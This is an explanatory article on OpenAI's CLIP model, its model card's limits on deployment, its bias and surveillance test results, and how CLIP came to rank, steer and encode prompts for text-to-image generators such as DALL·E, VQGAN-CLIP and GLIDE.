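# CLIP's model card and its use in image generators: what a statement of intended use can do for a reused component

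## What are CLIP, a text-to-image generator and a model card?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a machine-learning model that measures how well an image and a piece of text match. OpenAI released it in January 2021 with a model card, a short document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, limits and test results. The card put every deployed use, roughly any use in a running product or service, out of scope for the time being. CLIP and an open replication of it nevertheless became standard parts of openly released text-to-image generators, which turn a written description into a picture.

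### CLIP's two encoders

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, here a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector with the same number of entries. CLIP then scales every vector to length one, so only its direction matters. The CLIP similarity of a picture and a sentence is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It measures how well the two match, and is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

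*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained the two networks on 400 million images, each paired with text, from public sources on the internet. To cover many subjects, OpenAI searched for texts containing one of 500,000 queries, drawn largely from the English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. Nobody labelled the images by hand or curated the pairs, and Radford and colleagues report that the models learned many social biases as a result.

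Their first attempt, a network that predicted each caption word by word, learned slowly. A simpler baseline, which predicted the words in the caption but not their order, learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs) three times as fast. CLIP matches images with captions instead of predicting words, which made learning another four times as fast.

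In each training step the two encoders process a batch of N pairs. N images and N texts allow N² combinations, of which N are real. Training raises the cosines of the N real pairs and lowers those of the other N² − N. Written out, the quantity that training minimises is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\alpha s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\alpha s_{ji}}}\right]$$

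where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between image i and text j, and α is a scaling factor that the training itself adjusts, up to a cap of 100. The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true text of image i among all the texts in the batch. The second is the probability that it gives to the true image of text i among all the images. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so blind guessing would give each true match a probability of 1 in 32,768 and a loss of about 10.4; perfect matching would bring the loss to zero.

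During CLIP's training, every image in a batch has its matching text in the same batch, so the right answer is never "none of these".

OpenAI published the trained weights (the numbers in the finished networks) but kept the 400 million pairs private, so outsiders who wanted to repeat the work needed their own data. Much of it came from LAION, a German non-profit. According to Bloomberg's *A High School Teacher’s Free Image Database Powers AI Unicorns* (2023), Christoph Schuhmann, a high school teacher near Hamburg, runs LAION with a small team of volunteers. LAION published the web-scraped datasets LAION-400M and LAION-5B. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022) reports that the larger dataset holds 5.85 billion image-text pairs.

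OpenCLIP is open-source software for training models like CLIP. The name also refers to the weights that LAION and others trained with it, mostly on LAION's data and separately from OpenAI's weights. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) reports that OpenAI's models and the OpenCLIP models improve differently with scale even though their architectures are identical, and attributes much of the difference to the training data.

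### Why some label always wins

A developer can turn CLIP into an image classifier without training anything. The developer writes down the possible labels as short texts ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat"), encodes them, and takes the cosine between each text and the image. The usage notes in the code repository, OpenAI's *CLIP*, then multiply the cosines by 100 and apply a softmax, a formula that converts any list of scores into shares that add up to one:

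$$p_k=\frac{e^{100\,s_k}}{\sum_j e^{100\,s_j}}$$

Suppose the cosines are 0.30 for the dog text and 0.20 for the cat text. Multiplied by 100 they become 30 and 20. The dog's share is

$$\frac{e^{30}}{e^{30}+e^{20}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10}}\approx 0.99995$$

A gap of a tenth between two cosines has turned into odds of about 22,000 to 1.

The percentages depend only on the differences between the cosines. Cosines of 0.05 and −0.05 would also give the first label 99.995 per cent, although neither text would then have much to do with the picture. If the only labels are dog and cat, a photograph of a teapot will be classified as one of them, possibly with near-certainty. Adding a label can also change the top result. If the developer adds a third text with a cosine of 0.31 to the original two, that text gets 73 per cent and the dog drops from 99.995 to 27.

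A small lead in cosine similarity is enough to give one label almost the entire share. In OpenAI's sample output for a picture of a diagram, the labels "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat" receive 99.3, 0.4 and 0.3 per cent. By the formula, the cosine similarity for "a diagram" was only about 0.055 higher than for "a dog".

Radford and colleagues call the choice of labels "class design", and they say of CLIP that "any developer can define a class and the model will provide some result". In their example, someone supplies pictures of a department store's customers and asks for the shoplifters, a task for which they say AI may be unfit. If the only labels are "a customer" and "a shoplifter", CLIP labels each person as one or the other. Its percentages only compare the listed labels with one another, so they don't show whether the list was sensible.

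A user can skip the softmax and accept an image only if its cosine similarity to a text exceeds a threshold. This allows for "no match" as an answer, but someone has to set the threshold, and it can be as arbitrary as a list of labels.

CLIP still had clear attractions for people building other systems. It reached 76.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples, matching the original ResNet-50, a well-known network that had trained on them. The same downloadable files also worked on images of pets, food, cars and street scenes, though Radford and colleagues found them weak at counting objects and at some specialised tasks, such as spotting tumours in tissue images.

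### How a diffusion generator works

CLIP does not generate images itself. The generators that adopted it are mostly diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise. During training, the developer adds varying amounts of random noise to real images, and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise the network predicts. After a few dozen to a thousand steps, an image remains.

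Denoising full-size pictures is computationally demanding. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reduced the computation by first compressing each image into a much smaller array, called its latent, and running the whole denoising process on the latent. A decoder then expands the final latent into a picture. Such a generator has three main parts: a text encoder, a denoising network, and an autoencoder that compresses images and expands latents.

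Without further input the denoiser would produce some plausible image or other. The text encoder's job is to make it produce the one in the prompt. Rombach and colleagues train the denoiser to minimise

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent with noise added for step t, ε is the noise actually added, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's prediction of it, y is the prompt, and τ is the text encoder. The prompt appears in the formula only as the vectors τ(y). Using these vectors to determine what the generator draws is called conditioning, and it is usually done through cross-attention. At several layers of the denoiser, the software compares each region of the unfinished picture with each vector from the prompt and mixes in information from those that fit best. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes this as letting different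 parts of the prompt influence different regions of the image. The denoiser has no other access to the prompt, so it cannot recover distinctions that the encoder loses.

Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder jointly with the denoiser. A builder can also take a finished encoder from elsewhere and leave it unchanged, as a frozen component. That is a large saving, and it is one of four ways for a model like CLIP to enter a generator:

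- Selecting training data. Text found next to an image on the web often has little to do with it. A builder can compute the CLIP similarity of every pair and throw out those below a threshold. LAION did so for LAION-5B with one of OpenAI's CLIP models, according to LAION's *Large Scale OpenCLIP*.
- Encoding the prompt. Only CLIP's text encoder takes part here, with no list of labels and no softmax. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, typically works this way, as *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) explains.
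- Steering or ranking outputs. In CLIP guidance, the software alters an unfinished image step by step so that its similarity to the prompt rises. A simpler method produces many images and keeps the ones with the best scores; OpenAI filtered the output of its first DALL-E generator with CLIP, as The Decoder's *new clip model aims to make stable diffusion even better* reports.
- Checking and grading results. A service can compare finished images with descriptions of unwanted content and block those that come too close. Researchers can average the CLIP similarity between prompts and images to score a generator.

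Tests of CLIP as a classifier are more relevant to its use in ranking images against a text than to its use as a prompt encoder. Ranking is close to what those tests measured. A prompt encoder passes its vectors to another network that learned its own way of using them, so an error rate from a labelling test does not translate directly into an error rate for generated pictures.

### The model card

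The model card is older than CLIP. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed it in a preprint and presented the paper at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. Until then, as *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) recounts, developers had compared models mainly by their performance on a whole test set. Such a figure can hide a great deal. Mitchell and colleagues point to commercial face recognition, whose disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women came to light only after companies had put the products into use and people whom they failed had spoken up. Their remedy was a document of one or two pages, published with the model, in nine sections:

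| Section | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Model Details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact address |
| Intended Use | Primary uses, primary users, out-of-scope uses |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and surroundings across which performance may vary |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, uncertainty |
| Evaluation Data | Test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, preprocessing |
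| Training Data | The same for the training data, as far as the developer can disclose it |
| Quantitative Analyses | Results for each factor singly and for factors in combination |
| Ethical Considerations | Sensitive data, risks and harms, mitigations, fraught uses |
| Caveats and Recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the tests |

Mitchell and colleagues modelled the out-of-scope uses entry on warning labels for food and toys and disclaimers in datasheets for electronic parts. One of their sample entries, "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", describes a technical limit. Their two worked examples go beyond technical limits. In the card for a smile detector, they call it unsuitable for detecting emotion because the people who labelled the photographs judged only outward appearance. In the card for a classifier of toxic comments, they write that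 its makers do not intend it for fully automated moderation. The classifier would run well without a human moderator, so this entry is advice about how to organise its use.

Model cards are intended for machine-learning practitioners, product developers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, and people affected by its results, who might use a card to seek redress. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that such documents serve practitioners and regulators better than affected people. Mitchell and colleagues describe product developers as working with "the model's predictions". This description does not fit a generator that borrows CLIP's text encoder, because the generator uses only the vectors from which CLIP would have computed its predictions. The proposal mentions fine-tuning and combining models as choices that a card could inform,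 but gives no guidance on what a card should say about them.

A licence, unlike a model card, grants permission. The owner of the rights in a work lets others copy, change or distribute it on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks those conditions can lose the permission and be sued. A downstream developer, meaning anyone who builds on a model that someone else released, breaks no legal term merely by acting against a card, unless a licence, a contract or a law makes the card's limits binding. The model card proposal includes the licence as one line under Model Details. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's usefulness depends on its writer's integrity, and they recommend third-party audits alongside it.

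CLIP came with both a model card and a licence. The card, reproduced on Hugging Face's *clip vit large patch14* page, names AI researchers as the primary intended users and lists deployed use as out of scope. The MIT licence allows commercial use, modification and redistribution, as Roboflow's *openai clip* page sets out, provided that copies keep the original copyright and permission notice. It does not require copies to include the model card.

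## What did OpenAI's card rule out, and on what evidence?

OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP presents the model as "a research output for research communities". OpenAI hoped that researchers would use CLIP to study zero-shot classification, which is classification without task-specific training, and to examine how such models might affect society. It added that it had not developed CLIP "for general model deployment", and that anyone who wanted to deploy a similar model would first have to study how it behaves in the setting where they planned to use it.

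### "Currently" and "always"

The card's broadest limit excludes any deployed use, "whether commercial or not", so it covers a charity's free app as well as a paid service. The word "currently" makes this exclusion temporary. OpenAI's stated reason was that its safety assessment had shown "a high need for task specific testing", because CLIP's performance varied so much with the list of categories a user supplied. OpenAI therefore considered "untested and unconstrained deployment" potentially harmful.

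That reason is narrower than the rule. A company that had thoroughly tested CLIP for one task with a fixed list of labels would have addressed the concern, but its product would still have been out of scope. OpenAI named no test result, date or procedure that would end the exclusion, and did not say who would decide.

A milder clause covers uses short of deployment. OpenAI's example is image search "in a constrained environment", which it does not recommend unless someone has tested CLIP thoroughly on the kind of images concerned and with "a specific, fixed class taxonomy", meaning an unchanging list of categories. This example is the card's only clue to what "deployed" means, since a search tool in a confined setting evidently does not count. The condition is hard to apply to image search, because people can type any query and so there is no fixed list to test. The CLIP paper had listed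 image retrieval and search among the tasks for which the model showed significant promise.

OpenAI ruled out certain surveillance and facial recognition uses "always" instead of "currently", and "regardless of performance of the model". It argued that using AI for such tasks "can be premature currently given the lack of testing norms and checks". Making CLIP more accurate would not supply the missing checks. But if lawmakers or professional bodies established the norms and checks, OpenAI's stated reason would no longer apply, while the exclusion would remain. OpenAI also did not list the "certain use cases" it excluded, so a shop that counts its visitors by camera could not tell from the card whether it was covered.

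OpenAI also wrote that users should keep to English, because it had not purposefully trained CLIP in any other language or evaluated it in one.

The card states its last limit separately, in its description of the training data. OpenAI had crawled a handful of websites and added existing collections such as YFCC100M, a large set of photographs and videos from Flickr. It crawled only websites with policies against excessively violent and adult images, and otherwise intervened little. It warned that the data best represents the people most connected to the internet, who tend to be younger, male and from more developed countries. OpenAI wrote that it did not intend the dataset as "the basis for any commercial or deployed model" and would not release it.

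CLIP is itself a model based on that dataset, so the sentence, read literally, rules out deploying CLIP at all. It omits the qualifier "currently", and testing could not lift the restriction because it would not change the data CLIP was trained on. But OpenAI may have meant only to explain why it kept the data private and to discourage anyone from training a new product on it. The sentence's placement favours this narrower reading, since OpenAI did not repeat the point among the out-of-scope uses.

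### Twenty-one labels for 10,000 faces

OpenAI's main evidence on bias comes from tests on FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced by age, gender and race, with two gender categories and seven racial ones. The tests appear in the CLIP paper, and *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, August 2021) reports most of them again.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether denigration, which they define as offensive or disparaging output, affected some groups more than others. They gave CLIP 10,000 FairFace images and 21 labels to choose from. Fourteen labels combined a race with a gender. The researchers added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). Every image showed a person, and nothing in the dataset marked anyone as a criminal, so any of the seven added labels was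 a wrong or baseless answer.

CLIP put 4.9 per cent of the images into a non-human class, with a confidence interval from 4.6 to 5.4. For images that FairFace labels Black the rate was about 14 per cent, and for every other group it was below 8. CLIP gave crime-related labels to 16.5 per cent of male images and 9.8 per cent of female ones. By race, the percentages were:

| FairFace race category | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
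|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

CLIP gave non-human labels to Black people far more often than to any other group, but it gave crime labels most often to White and Indian people. The competing labels may partly explain this difference. In another FairFace test, CLIP assigned the right racial category to only 58.3 per cent of White faces, against 91.3 per cent of all other faces combined. Web captions seldom mention that a person is white, so the label for White people may match White faces only weakly, making it easier for another label on the list to score higher. This is conjecture, but it fits the way CLIP divides its percentages among the labels it is given.

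In the card, OpenAI leaves out the figures for crime-related and non-human labels, but mentions "significant disparities with respect to race and gender" and refers readers to the paper. The accuracy figures it does give are more flattering: above 96 per cent for gender in every racial group, about 93 per cent for race and about 63 per cent for age. These match the paper's results for a linear probe, a simple classifier that the researchers trained on FairFace using CLIP's image vectors. Without that extra training, accuracy on age was 57.1 per cent for White faces and 54.3 per cent for the rest, and accuracy on race was 58.3 per cent for White faces. The card does not include these results, although OpenAI had built CLIP to explore classification without extra training.

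The clearest result was that CLIP gave the added labels to people under 20 more often than to any other age group. About 18 per cent of people under 20 received a crime-related label and 14 per cent a non-human one. The fourteen labels for people covered men and women but not children. The researchers then repeated the test with the label "child" added. The next table gives the percentage of each age group that received either kind of label before and after this change.

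| Age | Original 21 labels | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3 | 2.3 |
| 3–9 | 35.0 | 4.3 |
| 10–19 | 29.5 | 14.7 |
| 20–29 | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| 30–39 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| 40–49 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| 50–59 | 19.1 | 18.6 |
| 60–69 | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Over 70 | 10.4 | 9.4 |

OpenAI reported in its announcement of CLIP that the combined error rate for people aged 0 to 20 fell from about 32.3 to 8.7 per cent. Most of the errors on small children had come from the lack of a suitable label. Rates barely changed for adults, who had suitable labels from the start.

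This experiment is the best support for the card's requirement of a fixed list of categories, because an earlier test no longer describes the classifier once a developer adds or removes a label. But the researchers broke down the second run's results only by age, so they do not show whether any change of labels would reduce the 14 per cent figure for Black people. In the card, OpenAI's remark that the disparities "could shift" with the choice of classes directly follows the sentence about race and gender, so a hurried reader could conclude that better labels had been shown to eliminate racial disparities.

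The choice of threshold also affects which labels CLIP gives to men and women. The researchers had CLIP return every label that scored above a set percentage for photographs of members of Congress. They first used a list of 300 occupations. With the threshold at 4 per cent, the leading labels for both sexes were sensible ones such as "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5 per cent, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

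They then used a second list, assembled from the labels that Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial services returned for the same photographs. CLIP attached words about hair and appearance more often to women and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. It attached only four occupations more often to women, three of them names for a television presenter and the fourth "judge". When the threshold was lowered to 0.5 per cent, clothing words such as "suit" and "tie" became prominent for men, but the kind of descriptive words attached to women remained uncommon for men.

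CLIP distinguished men from women in the same photographs with 100 per cent accuracy, so a developer who checked only that figure would have found nothing wrong. Agarwal and colleagues say that the labels lower down the list raise the question of what "sufficiently safe behaviour" would look like, but they do not answer it. Without an answer, nobody could say when the restriction that the card described as applying "currently" should end. Agarwal and colleagues also say that their experiments are not comprehensive and are meant to prompt further inquiry.

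### Security cameras and celebrities

The CLIP paper has a separate set of tests on surveillance. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they included the subject to help the research community anticipate what increasingly general vision models would make possible and to aid the development of norms and checks, not out of enthusiasm for surveillance.

OpenAI's researchers took 515 images from 12 video sequences, filmed by surveillance cameras in real outdoor places, and wrote captions for them by hand. CLIP had to choose the caption that described the main subject, such as an empty car park or a school campus, from at least six options. It was right 91.8 per cent of the time. The researchers then added at least one caption that was nearly right, for instance "parking lot with red car" where the car was white. Accuracy fell to 51.1 per cent, and CLIP chose the nearly right caption in 40.7 per cent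 of cases, which accounts for the whole drop. CLIP could still identify the kind of place, but it was unreliable on the sort of detail for which someone might watch a camera. Its results were close to random in a further test, with two options per image, of whether it could detect a small feature such as a person standing in a corner.

The first score, 91.8 per cent, would on its own have made CLIP look fairly capable at this work. The score dropped to 51.1 per cent because the wording of the options changed, which was also why errors on children had fallen.

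To test facial recognition, the researchers gave CLIP photographs from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity pictures taken in uncontrolled conditions, with the celebrities' names as labels. CLIP picked the right name 59.2 per cent of the time from 100 candidates, 43.3 per cent from 1,000 and 42.2 per cent from 2,000. It had learned to link faces with names from captions on the web, without being trained specifically to recognise these people.

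The researchers judged this well short of commercial products such as Google's celebrity recognition service. Celebrities are also an easy case, since the web holds many captioned pictures of them. CelebA contains disproportionately many lighter-skinned faces, and the researchers could not control for race, gender or age. But they expected that better models would need fewer pictures of a person to learn a name, and so could identify less famous people.

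OpenAI judged that CLIP had little to offer for common surveillance tasks, because better specialised systems and large datasets already existed. It worried about unusual tasks for which no dataset existed, where a model that needs only a typed list of labels could lower the skill required to build a surveillance tool.

That assessment explains why OpenAI's permanent exclusion does not depend on performance. CLIP's scores were too modest to make it a leading surveillance system, but a better model would have removed any objection based on poor accuracy. The tests support a concern about how easily people could build surveillance tools, but they do not by themselves justify the word "always", which rests on OpenAI's judgement about missing norms.

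### The model OpenAI tested and the models it released

VentureBeat's *Audit finds gender and age bias in OpenAI's CLIP model* presented the work of Agarwal and colleagues as an OpenAI audit. The audit was internal, since five of the six authors worked at OpenAI and the sixth, Jack Clark, had done his part while he was there. Their paper repeats the numbers from the CLIP paper, so it does not independently confirm them. It also leaves out the security camera test.

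Agarwal and colleagues mainly contributed an argument about what makes a model "better", which in computer vision usually means scoring higher on a chosen task. They consider this inaccurate for a model that will be deployed, "and potentially dangerously so", because such scores don't show how the model behaves with other labels, in other settings and towards different people. They want the meaning of "better" to include a model's likely effects and uses too, and they want developers to teach users how to choose classes carefully. The card contains a shorter version of this argument. OpenAI listed 33 datasets on which it had measured CLIP, many with strong results, and still declined to recommend deployment.

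Agarwal and colleagues also specify which CLIP they tested. OpenAI trained several sizes, and the FairFace test with the added labels used ViT-L/14. The name stands for a large "vision transformer", a type of neural network, that processes an image in squares of 14 by 14 pixels. It was not among the first weights that outsiders could download:

| Released | CLIP weights |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | ResNet-50, ViT-B/32 |
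| March 2021 | ResNet-101, ResNet-50x4 |
| July 2021 | ResNet-50x16, ViT-B/16 |
| January 2022 | ResNet-50x64, ViT-L/14 |
| April 2022 | ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels |

For the first year, outsiders could read about the errors of ViT-L/14 but could run only other versions of CLIP, for which there was less evidence. In the celebrity test, ResNet-50x4 reached 52.8 per cent among 100 names, compared with 59.2 per cent for ViT-L/14, so weights that OpenAI released in March 2021 could already name faces. OpenAI reported results on denigrating labels only for ViT-L/14. Its *Model Card* for the ViT-B/32 weights nevertheless has the same paragraphs on bias and the same accuracy figures as the ViT-L/14 card, and differs from it in the line that names the architecture.

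The card for ViT-L/14 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, opens with a note that it was modified from the one in OpenAI's official repository. Its revision history (OpenAI, 2022) shows that a user called valhalla created the file on 26 January 2022 and edited it on 14 March. The card still gives January 2021 as the model's date and still places deployed use "currently" out of scope. Although this release came a year after the first, the card contains no new test and no statement on whether OpenAI had reconsidered.

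An automatic tool generated the card for the 336-pixel weights in OpenAI's Hugging Face repository, *clip-vit-large-patch14-336*. Its "Intended uses & limitations" section contains only the words "More information needed", so someone who found CLIP through that page would have seen none of the exclusions.

### Only classification

In all of OpenAI's tests for bias and surveillance, CLIP is given a picture and chooses among texts. OpenAI measured how often CLIP gave a photograph of a Black person the label "gorilla", but not what another system would draw from CLIP's text vector for "a criminal" or "a doctor". The list of 33 datasets includes two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30 and MSCOCO, but no test of image generation.

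The card does not discuss image generation or the use of the text encoder without the image encoder. Its central recommendation, testing with a fixed list of classes, has no obvious meaning for a generator whose users type free text. The phrase "any deployed use case of the model" is broad, but it is debatable whether it covers a product that uses only CLIP's text encoder. The card contains no evidence about that use, favourable or unfavourable.

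### Permission in one file, advice in another

The MIT licence on the code repository permits commercial use, which the card lists as out of scope. OpenAI links to the card at the top of the repository's front page, as one of four links. The page's own text includes installation commands and classification examples but no limits on use.

The licence and the model card do not contradict each other, because the licence grants permission and the card only gives advice. The licence also disclaims all warranties, as Roboflow notes, so a company that deploys CLIP cannot rely on an assurance from OpenAI that it works. OpenAI did not vouch for CLIP's fitness as a product in the card either.

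The combination of licence and card still confused users. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Question regarding CLIP's model open-sourceness and commerciality*, a self-described beginner wanted to compare texts and images in a project and could not reconcile the MIT licence with the card's exclusion of any deployed use. Someone replied that the licence allows commercial use and that the card "just mentions that they haven't assessed commercial applications". The reply is right about permission but makes the card sound weaker than it is. OpenAI also excluded non-commercial deployment, gave a reason to expect harm, and ruled out surveillance regardless of any assessment. The beginner then asked about a model that others had derived from CLIP and was told that its own permissive licence allowed the use, with no further mention of the card.

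The MIT licence may not cover the weights. Cubert, a company that redistributes the 336-pixel version for its own software, examined the question in *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)* (2026). The licence file is in the code repository, but the code downloads the weights from a separate server. Cubert found no licence statement for the weights and no licence tag on OpenAI's Hugging Face copies. It therefore marked the licence of its copy as "unknown", included the MIT text anyway, and offered to take the file down if a rights holder objected.

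## How did CLIP come to steer image generators?

On 5 January 2021, OpenAI announced both CLIP and DALL·E, its first text-to-image generator, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts DALL-E for generating images from text* reported. OpenAI had used CLIP to choose which of DALL·E's pictures to show, so CLIP had a part in image generation from the day of its release.

### Choosing among 512 pictures

DALL·E can generate pictures without CLIP. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 12 billion parameters. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) describe how they compressed each training picture into a 32 by 32 grid of tokens, each with 8,192 possible values, and placed these after the caption's tokens. They then trained the network on 250 million image-text pairs to predict every token from the ones before it. Given a new caption,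 DALL·E generates the picture's 1,024 tokens one at a time, sampling each at random, so the same caption yields a different picture every time.

Reranking keeps only the pictures whose CLIP similarity to the caption is highest. OpenAI's announcement post, *DALL·E* (2021), showed the top 32 of 512 pictures for each caption and said that reranking could have "a dramatic impact on sample quality". Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues also generated 512 pictures per caption in their experiments unless they stated otherwise. When human judges compared DALL·E's pictures, as reranked by CLIP, with those from an earlier generator, DF-GAN, they found DALL·E's more realistic 90.0 per cent of the time and a better match to the caption 93.3 per cent of the time.

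A later OpenAI experiment gives some idea of how much CLIP contributed to DALL·E's results. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, asked people to compare pictures from their new generator, GLIDE, with pictures from DALL·E. GLIDE won 83 per cent of the comparisons on how well the picture matched the caption when DALL·E's pictures were unselected, and 71 per cent when they were selected using CLIP's ranking. On photorealism, GLIDE's win rate fell only from 91 to 89 per cent. Selection by CLIP made DALL·E's pictures fit their captions better but did little for their realism, roughly as one would expect from a score that measures only how well picture and caption match.

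Reranking can only choose among the pictures a generator produces, without changing the generator. Outsiders could not try it on DALL·E because OpenAI did not release the transformer, but they did have CLIP's weights.

### Following CLIP's gradient

Within weeks, hobbyists were using CLIP to steer image generators. ML Berkeley's *Alien Dreams*, a history of the art scene that resulted, calls CLIP a "natural language steering wheel" for generators. Many of those generators had not been trained on text.

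The method works because CLIP's similarity score is differentiable, so software can calculate how the score would change if each number describing a picture changed slightly. Together, these rates of change are called the gradient. Moving all the numbers a small step along the gradient produces a picture with a slightly higher similarity score, and the software can then repeat the calculation on the new picture.

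Ryan Murdock applied this to BigGAN, a network that turns a vector into a picture in a single pass, and called the result Big Sleep. The code repository *big-sleep* let anyone with a graphics card run his method with a one-line command. Ecosyste.ms dates the repository to 18 January 2021, thirteen days after OpenAI announced CLIP.

The best-known successor combined CLIP with VQGAN, a network that compresses pictures into latents and decodes latents back into pictures. Katherine Crowson had the idea, Murdock developed a very similar technique at about the same time, and the method was public from April 2021. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, describe the procedure:

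1. Start with a latent z. For a new picture it comes from random pixels, and for an edit it comes from the picture to be changed.
2. Decode z into a picture and make many altered copies of it, with random crops, flips, distortions, colour changes and noise.
3. Encode the copies with CLIP's image encoder and the prompt with its text encoder, and measure how far apart the vectors are.
4. Change z slightly so that the average distance falls, then return to the second step. Crowson and colleagues did this 400 times per picture.

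With M altered copies and a latent of N numbers, the basic update is

$$z\leftarrow z-\eta\,\nabla_z\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m(z)^2+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i^2\right]$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the angle between CLIP's vector for the m-th copy and its vector for the prompt, and η is the step size, which an optimisation algorithm adjusts during the run. The second term keeps the latent's numbers small, because without it patches of unwanted texture tended to appear. The copies are needed because the gradient from a single picture is erratic. A dog usually remains a dog in a cropped or mirrored copy, so averaging over copies favours changes that affect the subject.

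Both networks stay fixed during this process, and only z changes. VQGAN takes no text, so the prompt affects the picture only through CLIP. Crowson and colleagues asked for paintings by six named artists and submitted the results to Google's reverse image search. Each time, the closest match was a real painting by the named artist. CLIP had learned from web captions what those artists' work looks like, much as it had learned celebrities' faces.

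VQGAN and CLIP together had 227 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as DALL·E, and needed no further training. Crowson and colleagues kept the memory requirement below 11 gigabytes so that the method would run on the graphics cards that Google offered free through its Colab service. But the method was slow. One picture took about 188 seconds on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre processor, and more than 15 minutes on the older K80. A small version of GLIDE that OpenAI released needed under 10 seconds on a V100, but training it took the equivalent of about 19,200 hours on that processor.

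The method worked well enough to support commercial apps. Crowson and colleagues count more than a dozen, including NightCafe and Wombo Art, and more than 10 million uses across the sites they list. They don't explain how they counted the uses and had an interest in a high number, but the apps certainly existed. A public app that runs both of CLIP's encoders on every customer's request is a deployed use on any ordinary reading of OpenAI's card. These apps predate Stable Diffusion and used all of CLIP, so the card applies to them whether or not it also covers a text encoder reused on its own.

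### GLIDE and the limits of guidance

OpenAI tried CLIP guidance on a diffusion model in GLIDE. At each step, a diffusion model predicts an average for the next, slightly less noisy picture, and then draws that picture at random from around the average. Nichol and colleagues shifted the average in the direction that raised CLIP's score:

$$\hat{\mu}(x_t\mid c)=\mu(x_t\mid c)+s\,\Sigma(x_t\mid c)\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(f(x_t)\cdot g(c)\big)$$

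In this formula, $x_t$ is the unfinished picture and c is the caption. The vectors f and g come from CLIP's image and text encoders, and their dot product is the similarity. Σ is the spread of the random draw. The developer chooses s, the strength of the guidance, and CLIP has no influence when s is zero.

CLIP was trained on finished pictures, but most of the pictures in a diffusion process are full of noise. Crowson had shown that the public CLIP weights could still guide a diffusion model with the help of tricks such as using altered copies of each picture. Nichol and colleagues instead trained new CLIP models on noisy pictures, and these performed better without needing those tricks.

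They compared this with classifier-free guidance, which needs no CLIP at all. The denoiser makes two predictions of the noise, one with the caption and one with an empty caption, and the software exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\hat{\epsilon}(x_t\mid c)=\epsilon(x_t\mid\varnothing)+s\,\big(\epsilon(x_t\mid c)-\epsilon(x_t\mid\varnothing)\big)$$

People judged pairs of pictures, and Nichol and colleagues converted the wins into Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players:

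| Judged on | No guidance | CLIP guidance | Classifier-free guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | −88.6 | −73.2 | 82.7 |
| Match to caption | −106.2 | 29.3 | 110.9 |

By the Elo formula, classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance in about 71 per cent of comparisons on realism and 62 per cent on the match to the caption. Compared with no guidance, CLIP guidance considerably improved the match but hardly affected realism, the same pattern as with reranking DALL·E's pictures.

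CLIP guidance raised CLIP similarity much more than classifier-free guidance did, although people thought its pictures matched the captions less well. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was finding pictures that exploit weaknesses in CLIP and score highly without showing what the caption describes. The same problem can arise whenever someone optimises a picture against CLIP and then evaluates it with CLIP.

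GLIDE also produced early evidence that an unfiltered component can weaken the safeguards of a cautious release. OpenAI published only a small GLIDE model, trained on data from which it had removed pictures of people and some violent images and hate symbols. Nichol and colleagues tested this model alone with adversarial prompts and found no recognisable humans in its output. They then ran it in Crowson's public program for CLIP-guided diffusion, where CLIP, trained on unfiltered data, enabled it to produce some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery.

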